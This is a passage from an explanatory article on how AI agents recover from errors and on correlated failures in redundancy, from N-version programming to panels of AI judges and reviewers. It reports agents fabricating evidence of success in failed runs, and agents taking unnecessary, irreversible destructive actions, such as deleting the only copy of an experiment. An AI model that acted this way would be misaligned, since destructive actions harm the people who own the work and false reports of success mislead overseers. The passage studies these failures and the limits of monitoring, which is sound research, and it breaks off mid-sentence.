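### How often do agents recover?

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs Rahman and colleagues studied. The rate was 72% for software tasks and 19% for terminal tasks.

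These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often agents succeed when they make no mistake. The published figures imply that runs without a marked mistake succeed about 76% of the time in software tasks and 51% of the time in terminal tasks. Runs with a marked mistake have a success rate only about 4 percentage points lower in software tasks, but 32 points lower in terminal tasks. Software agents may be good at repairing their mistakes, or many of the mistakes may not have mattered much. The comparison doesn't control for task difficulty, so some of the gap in terminal tasks may reflect harder tasks rather than damage from the mistakes.

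A stricter definition of an error also makes errors look rarer and recovery look harder. Zhao and colleagues counted any problematic step and found that 71% of successful terminal runs had recovered from at least one error. Rahman and colleagues counted only steps that led away from every solution, which leaves out many small errors that agents fix immediately. Only 23% of the solved terminal runs in their study contained a marked mistake.

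Researchers have also built benchmarks to measure how agents recover from errors. *SecondChance* (2026), one such benchmark, notes that these benchmarks differ first in where the errors come from. Some plant errors, while others use mistakes that agents made themselves. *UndoBench* (2026) injects faults while agents use tools. *GTAGym* (2026) follows agents after their first error in video games. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) restarts desktop agents partway through runs that the same agents had failed. *When to Intervene?* looks at whether agents repaired each error in ordinary desktop and web runs.

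| Study | Errors | What counts as recovery | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Agents' own | Solving the task | 72% software, 19% terminal |
| *When to Intervene?* | Agents' own | Resolving the error itself | 55% desktop, 33% web |
| *GTAGym* | Agents' own | Finishing or making progress again within ten decisions | 32% |
| Hu and colleagues | Agents' own, from failed runs | Completing the task in at least one of three tries | At most 25.5% |
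| *UndoBench* | Injected | Completing a task the agent could do without faults | 47% |

Agents can repair an error and still fail the task. In *When to Intervene?*, the median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, but only 18% of those in which they repaired only some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. This fits the assumption that a single unrepaired error usually makes the task fail, although hard tasks probably also produce more errors that agents can't repair.

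The rates in Hu and colleagues' benchmark are low partly because it uses only failed runs, which excludes every mistake the agent had already overcome. The timing of the restart made less difference than one would expect from a cascade of errors. GPT-5.5 completed 20% of tasks when it resumed immediately after its mistake, before building on it, and 19% when it resumed 25 steps later. The later restarts used fewer cases, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, accumulated damage can't explain all of the agent's difficulties.

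*UndoBench* controls for task difficulty better because agents attempted the same tasks with and without faults. They succeeded 83.5% of the time without faults, but recovered on fewer than half of those tasks when faults occurred. Protection against carrying out the same action twice raised the recovery rate from 43% with simple retries to 53%, so recovery depends partly on the software around the model.

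Newer models appear to recover more often. On tasks where all three models in *When to Intervene?* made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 44%. In *GTAGym*, OpenAI's Astra recovered from 66% of first errors and Sol from 49%, compared with 22% to 26% for the other four. Each model was recovering from its own errors, so the models with higher rates may have made mistakes that were easier to fix. But if recovery has improved this much, the stable shape of METR's success curves is even less likely to measure self-correction.

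Training can improve recovery from errors. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 examples in which an agent inherits a mistake and then completes the task. The model then detected 35% of its inherited errors, up from 20%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised the rate only to 24%. The recovery examples also helped more than the successful runs on tasks that the model started from scratch.

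### What does feedback do?

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal tasks to feedback. Software agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes but usually solved the task anyway. On this account, a failing test exposes a mistake the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but had no comparable way to check their repairs.

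This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the feedback. A command line also returns error messages, and agents solved fewer terminal tasks even in runs with no annotated mistake. Rahman and colleagues call the comparison between domains "directional".

Experiments show that feedback affects whether an agent notices a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials, injecting faults into their tools. The models treated the fault as a problem 91% of the time when the tool reported an error, but 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials that had none. Telling the models to check the result after each call did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of fault.

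Noticing a mistake often isn't enough to fix it. In TRAVERSE's software runs, agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they noticed their first mistake. In terminal runs, they solved it 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. Hu and colleagues found a similarly small gap in resumed runs, where agents succeeded 15.6% of the time if they noticed the inherited error and 12.2% if they didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

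Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the 95 failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure became apparent. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the false belief or other faulty state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

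The last finding does not show that agents never correct false beliefs, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded an error in each whose consequences lasted to the end. If an agent had fully corrected such an error, the run might have succeeded and never entered the sample. The finding that agents had contrary evidence and ignored it is more informative, but we would also need to know how often agents in successful runs ignore such evidence.

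Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This difference probably exaggerates the value of responding. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came while the run could still be saved, and that period often ended early. In successful runs, a response counted whenever it came.

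Another possible remedy is to have the agent undo its mistake before continuing. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, put desktop agents into a wrong state and checked whether they returned to the earlier, correct one. Agents that carried on rarely did. When the researchers told agents to restore the earlier state and showed them what it looked like, the rate at which they restored it rose by about 18 percentage points on average.

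The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70% to 72%, while that of EvoCUA-32B, a weaker desktop agent, fell from 55% to 52%. With only two runs per condition, either change could be noise. Attempted repairs can also introduce new errors. Bang and colleagues observed agents that wrongly believed they had restored the earlier state and then acted on that belief.

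Restoring an earlier state also doesn't help if the agent makes the same choice again. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

Giving agents general advice about recovering from errors has had mixed results. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder after a tool failed. In three main comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points, though the last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes are missing. A revised version of the advice helped the older GPT-4o mini, but Sol and Claude already completed the recoverable cases without it.

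### Failures that look like successes

About 84% of failed software and terminal runs in TRAVERSE ended on a step annotators had labelled correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent, because nothing in the final step shows what went wrong.

This figure partly reflects the fact that most steps are correct, including 89% of all terminal steps. Failed runs with no wrong step also count as silent by definition, and they make up about half of the silent failures. But roughly 70% of failed runs with a marked mistake still ended on a correct step, so the last step is a poor guide to whether anything went wrong earlier.

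An agent's own report can also be misleading, particularly when a run is failing. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer be saved in practice.

AI models have trouble finding the first mistake in a run even when they can read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the first wrong step in flawed runs. The best accuracy was 27% for software tasks and 32% for terminal tasks. Counting answers within three steps of the correct one raised the best results to 49% and 54%.

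Detecting whether a run contains a mistake looks easier, mostly because mistakes were common in the test. The usual score, F1, combines the share of flawed runs that the judge flags with the share of flagged runs that are flawed. The best judge scored 88% on terminal runs, but flagging every run would have scored 86%, because three quarters of them contained a mistake. On software runs, the best score was 70%, compared with 68% for flagging every run.

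More specialized methods did better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labels, and it located mistakes more accurately than the much larger general models. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task gave a success rate of 90%, compared with 82% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. *Error Trace Regression* uses statistics to compare each step with what is normal in healthy runs. It reports finding 81% of the steps where failures began, but this isn't directly comparable because the tasks were different.

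Catching a mistake while the agent is still working is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial runs and judge whether each had passed the point after which no correction succeeded. It identified 18% of the runs that had passed this point when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before they reached that point.

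A run can solve its task and still do harm. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the grader still marked the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues audited all the runs for safety and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk.

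More than half of these actions occurred in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The labels track whether a step helps or hinders the task, so they can miss damage to anything else. Between 3 and 14 of the 1,147 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI judge did the audit. Such runs are rare, but neither the final score nor a count of wrong steps would reliably reveal them.

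## What do engineers know about failures that share a cause?

Because an agent's mistakes are hard to prevent and spot, people add safeguards, such as a second agent that checks the first or a vote among several attempts. Engineers have long protected machines with backups in the same way. If a component fails once in every hundred times it is needed, two independent components should both fail only once in ten thousand. Real pairs usually fail together more often than that because something they share can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

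The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's position and orientation, so that one could take over if the other failed. But both ran the same software, which tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it, and they shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The backup would have helped if a part had broken, but it couldn't help here because it had the same design mistake.

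Components can also share an environment or an operator. A technician who miscalibrates one sensor may well miscalibrate the spare in the same way. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

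Copies of a program share all its faults, so a software backup has to be a different program. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system adopts the majority answer. Engineers hope that different people will make different mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

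Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. They compared the results with those of another version that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

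The versions rarely failed. Six passed all one million tests, and the average version failed about 700. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, each at its observed rate, we would expect about 127 such tests. At least three versions failed together on 704 tests, when we would expect fewer than one.

Voting still helped on average. Across every possible trio of versions, a majority vote failed an average of about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If failures had been independent, it would have failed about one in a million. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

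About half of the faults affected more than one version. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version failed all 37 of those too. Every fault that affected more than one version involved versions from both universities, so a shared background doesn't explain the overlap. The students gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

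Programs that contain the same mistake don't always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but the failures coincided on only eight tests.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the result reflected poor programming. They objected that the program was small, that the student programmers had followed no common development standards and that there had been too little testing. They later ran their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

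In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults can't test independence, because many of the faults that had made their own versions fail together looked unrelated and sometimes occurred in quite different parts of the programs. A test of independence has to check whether versions fail on the same input, and they found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had done this.

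The strongest evidence on their side came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions from four universities, which also found that the versions did not fail independently. The experiment used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on the team.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the system at least detects a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. Which side is right depends on what the system can safely do next. In a Swedish railway system they described in 1986, two programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. Stopping a train is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight has no equally safe option.

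Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than the dispute suggests. They claimed only that independence did not hold for this program, and that reliability estimates that assume independence could therefore be too optimistic.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

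P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the remaining 1% causes half of all programs to fail. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as often. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too. Keeping the programmers apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but their programs can still fail on the same hard inputs.

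If a single error makes a run fail, an agent completes more long tasks when its errors are concentrated in a few runs. But a system with backups fails only if all its components fail at once, so it is less reliable when their failures are concentrated on the same few inputs.

The effect can be large even when most inputs are easy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five programs fails about 100 times less often than the average program, but it would fail more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent. To get below one failure in a billion, the system would need 17 versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

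Adding versions can even make a vote worse. If 60% of programs get a certain input wrong, a majority of three programs picked at random is wrong on it 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large group is almost always wrong.

The model explains why failures coincide, but it is hard to use to predict how often they will in a new system, because estimating *θ* requires many independently written versions of the same program. Hardly anyone has these outside an experiment.

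### Deliberately different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, and the variance becomes a covariance:

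P(both fail) = (average of *θ*ᴬ) × (average of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ.

A covariance can be negative. In the example above, if another method also had trouble with 1% of inputs, but with no overlap, two programs, one written with each method, would never fail on the same input. That is better than independence. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the two programs fail together on 0.125% of inputs. That is half as often as two programs written with one method, but still 50 times as often as independence predicts.

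Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. But they think deliberately using different methods is probably safer than leaving the choice to chance, if the methods are equally reliable and the system works as long as either program does. If one method is much less reliable, writing both programs with the better method may be safer than using one of each. In a majority vote among three programs, mixing methods can make failure more likely.

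Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software for the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Separate versions don't protect against those mistakes if every team works from the same requirements.

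### The beta factor

Hardware engineers often summarize dependence in one number. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the simplest model, any such cause disables all the components at once, and they otherwise fail independently. If each of two components fails with probability *p*, then approximately

P(both fail) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

Suppose each of two components fails on 1% of demands and *β* is 10%. A common cause then disables both on 0.1% of demands. Each component also fails on its own on 0.9% of demands, and these separate failures coincide on 0.0081% of demands. In total, both fail on about 0.108% of demands, almost 11 times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. The table shows the number of joint failures per million demands.

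| *β* | Two components, both fail | Three components, all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |

At a *β* of 10%, a third component hardly helps, because it doesn't prevent failures from common causes. Making each component more reliable makes the prediction that assumes independence even less accurate. If each fails on only 0.1% of demands and *β* is still 10%, two components fail together about 100 times as often as predicted. When failures are rare, *β* is close to the correlation between the components' failures.

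Engineers estimate *β* with a structured checklist (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*). It typically covers things such as whether the components are in separate places, have different designs or share a maintenance crew. The resulting number is a judgement, and it is hard to check because joint failures are rare. Multiplying failure rates gives a lower rate, which takes more testing to confirm. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

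The simple model also overestimates how many components a common cause disables. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no test made more than eight of the 27 versions fail, and 551 of the 1,255 joint failures involved only two versions. A single *β* can describe a pair of components, but it would badly misrepresent a group of 27.

A checklist of shared parts can also miss the problem that Eckhardt and Lee identified. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who apply the beta factor to AI auditors, acknowledge that two reviewers that share no parts may still overlook the same hard cases. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply the beta factor to three AI agents that vote in *More Agents, More Reliable*, but they try values from 0 to 100% instead of measuring it.

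### When one failed step leads to another

The beta factor describes components that fail on the same demand. Safety analysts face a similar problem when one person carries out several steps in a row. Suppose an operator has to reopen two valves after maintenance and forgets each valve 1% of the time. If the two errors were independent, both valves would stay closed once in 10,000 times. But an operator who forgot the first valve may have skipped that whole page of the procedure, and so would miss the second valve too.

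The usual way to adjust for this comes from a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst starts with *k*, the chance that a step fails if the previous step has no influence on it. The analyst then judges how closely the two steps are connected, for example in purpose, place and time, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of the handbook's formulas have the same form:

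P(step fails, given that the previous one failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. With high dependence, an operator who forgets one valve has a 50.5% chance of forgetting the other, so both stay closed about once in 200 times.

The same formula can describe the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, which made errors far more often right after a wrong step than after a correct one. The table compares these agents with THERP's levels, using the error rate after a correct step as *k*.

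| Level of dependence | *a* | Error rate after an error, software (*k* = 3.0%) | Error rate after an error, terminal (*k* = 5.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Low | 5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Moderate | 14% | 16.9% | 18.8% |
| High | 50% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents, observed | 39% software, 56% terminal | 40.4% | 58.1% |

On THERP's scale, software agents fall between moderate and high dependence, and terminal agents slightly above high. An agent's consecutive steps are therefore about as dependent as closely linked tasks that one operator performs in quick succession.

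The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. THERP's levels are meant to capture the influence of one step on the next, while the agents' rates also reflect differences between runs. THERP's formula also considers only the step immediately before, but the agents seem to have remained more likely to err for more than one step after an error.

THERP's numbers are not a firm standard either. Yang and Park report that the values of *a* had no documented basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once there were data. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory also criticize the dependence levels for covering the range inconsistently. For example, there is no level between 14% and 50%, where the software agents fall.

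Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from data, using students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two students who got both actions wrong. One of the 100% estimates came from a single student who failed both actions.

They also had to assume a value for *k*, and chose 0.1%. That looks low for these students, who failed the first action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. If *k* is too low, the formula counts ordinary mistakes as dependence. In one pair, a quarter of the students who failed the first action also failed the second, which gives an *a* of about 25%. If students would have failed the second action 20% of the time anyway, *a* would be about 6%. Differences in skill between the students could also explain some of the apparent dependence.

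In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next task, then recalculates the chance of error in that situation instead of assigning a fixed level of dependence. This would suit the agent that built a website in the wrong directory. Its mistake meant that the later step that needed the code repository would fail, but gave the agent no obvious reason to write worse code in the meantime.

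## Do repeated runs, different models and AI reviewers fail together?

Retries, second models and AI reviewers are backups for an agent. Like backup hardware and software, they help less if whatever made the first attempt fail also makes the backup fail.

### Three attempts at the same task

*Capable but Unreliable* uses data from the Toolathlon benchmark. The data include three complete runs for each of 2,286 combinations of AI model and task, and 23.6% of those runs succeeded. The table compares the results with two simple statistical models. In the first, every run has an independent 23.6% chance of success.

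The second is a mixture with numbers that fit the results. In it, an agent never succeeds on 61% of the combinations, always succeeds on 9%, and has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the other 30%.

| Successful runs out of three | Observed | Same chance for every run | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 44.5% | 64.8% |
| One | 11.7% | 41.4% | 11.3% |
| Two | 10.8% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
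| Three | 12.5% | 1.3% | 12.8% |

The correlation between runs measures how far the results are from independence. If we pick two runs of the same model on the same task, both succeed 16.1% of the time. Independence predicts 5.6% (0.236²), and if the two runs always turned out alike, the figure would be 23.6%. The observed figure is a little over halfway between them:

correlation = (0.161 − 0.056) / (0.236 − 0.056) ≈ 0.58.

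An agent that has failed once therefore succeeds on its next attempt about 10% of the time, not 24%.

Each run starts afresh, so the first failure doesn't cause the second. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between repeated samples from one model to some questions being harder than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this with data from 15 small models that estimated quantities. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03).

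In the mixture, three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success on the even-chance tasks and no chance on the impossible ones. A user usually can't tell in advance which kind of task they have, but each failure makes the impossible kind more likely. After three failures, a fourth attempt has a 3% chance of success.

The correlation of 0.58 reflects differences between models as well as differences between tasks. The best of the 22 models succeeded in 38.6% of its runs. Even if every model had scored either that or zero, differences in overall success rates would account for only about 0.2 of the 0.58. The rest must come from the tasks, including tasks that suit some models better than others. The correlation would be different for someone who always uses the same model, and might be different for a newer model that passes most of these tasks. But the leading models in *APIFlow-Bench*,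 which passed far more often, also tended to fail the same tasks each time.

Voting among repeated runs has a similar limit. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*.

### Does a different model help?

A second model helps most if it has trouble with different tasks from the first. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No vote or other method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right.

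Chen compared this rate with the prediction of a standard correlation model, in which one shared factor, such as the difficulty of the problem, affects every AI model's chance of failing. When fitted to how often pairs of AI models fail together, it predicts that all 67 will fail on 2.1% of problems. The observed rate is about 2.5 times as high (90% interval: 1.7 to 3.4). The prediction matches the observed rate for two AI models but falls further below it as the group grows.

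How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often a larger group does. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so the pairwise correlation is zero. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But if the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong on a quarter, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

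Chen attributes the excess to a small set of problems that are too hard for every model, which a smooth spread of difficulty can't represent. This is plausible, but errors in the answer key would also cause every model to be marked wrong. The correlation model predicts about seven shared failures, so ten such errors would be enough to explain the other ten. The size of the excess also depends on the method. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers would put it at 32 times the prediction, but Chen rejects that figure as an artefact. On a harder set of maths problems, all the models failed together slightly less often (4.4%), but the excess was 8.3 times because the prediction was lower.

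The same pattern appeared in programming, where all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems. But for each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then asked 79 of these questions without the answer options, and every model failed the same ten. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will probably guess right, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer. A panel of five AI judges graded the open answers, though, so mistakes the judges shared could have affected this result.

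A correct answer from one model in a group helps only if there is a way to identify it. The best single model in the main maths test scored 83.6%, while at least one model was right on 94.8% of problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Such errors are the worst kind for a vote because matching wrong answers can outvote the correct one.

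Majority votes can also do badly simply because weak models outvote a strong one. Chen tested every trio from a group of 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 2 points below the trio's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones. Among models of similar accuracy, though, combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by about 2.7 points. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from the same model. Using different models therefore offers some protection, but much less than independent errors would.

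This protection may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models that shared a developer or architecture.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a practical task, in which models read web pages about chemicals and listed the official hazard statements. Three models each processed nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 87 runs, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 90. The majority vote failed once in 90, which was better than the two weaker models but slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

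That one failure occurred when a server error removed Gemini's answer and left only two voters. Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that adding models doesn't help when the software that combines the answers fails. They calculate that if this software failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the two models' failures are correlated. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures involved one substance, and all of Qwen's involved three others. If those substances were picked at random from the seven that caused any trouble or had more than one hazard statement, the two models' substances would more likely than not be different.

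### How much does a panel of AI reviewers add?

Developers often use language models to judge other models' work, and some use a panel of several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. The effective sample size converts a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*).

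The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging the votes of *n* independent judges reduces the variance by a factor of *n*. If the judges' votes have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be with independent judges. The effective size falls from *n* at a correlation of 0 to 1 at a correlation of 1. As the panel grows, the effective size approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is equivalent to more than two independent judges.

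*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective size was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

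All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had had the same error rates but erred independently.

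Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the judges' answers did little to change how alike their errors were. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

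Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the effective size was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was 2.0 on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two responses and the right answer was clearer.

Kohli also estimates that panels of humans have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favours the humans, because the right answer was whatever most of them said. A mistake that most humans shared would count as correct.

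A second study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found somewhat more independence. Its ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The number of independent votes a panel is worth therefore varies with the panel and the task, and isn't always two.

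### Blind spots that every reviewer shares

When reviewers look for rare but serious errors, the rate at which they all miss the same error matters most. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of an agent's errors. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of the errors get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, at least 5% do.

| Number of reviewers | No misses shared | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
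|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

This is the beta-factor model applied to reviewers. Errors that all the reviewers miss will get through however large the panel is, as Ghanem and Al-Bander show. A less accurate reviewer with different blind spots can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than another good one of the same kind. If two reviewers share half of their misses, adding a third like them reduces the errors that get through from 5.3% to 5.0%, while adding one who misses 30% of errors for unrelated reasons reduces them to 1.6%.

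The effective sample size can obscure this floor because it measures how much an average of votes varies, not how often all reviewers are wrong at once. When half of the misses are shared, the correlation between reviewers is about 0.47, so a very large panel has an effective size of about two. Two independent reviewers would both miss 1% of errors, but this panel misses 5%.

In Kohli's results, the average judge was wrong on 32% of the sentence pairs, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1%. About one in six of a typical judge's mistakes were therefore made by the whole panel. This fraction could be different for reviewers who look for errors in an agent's work, particularly if they run on the same model as the agent.

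### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that repetition can work comes from a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

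MAKER treats each move as a separate task. A fresh call to the model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects several answers and accepts the first one to get three votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

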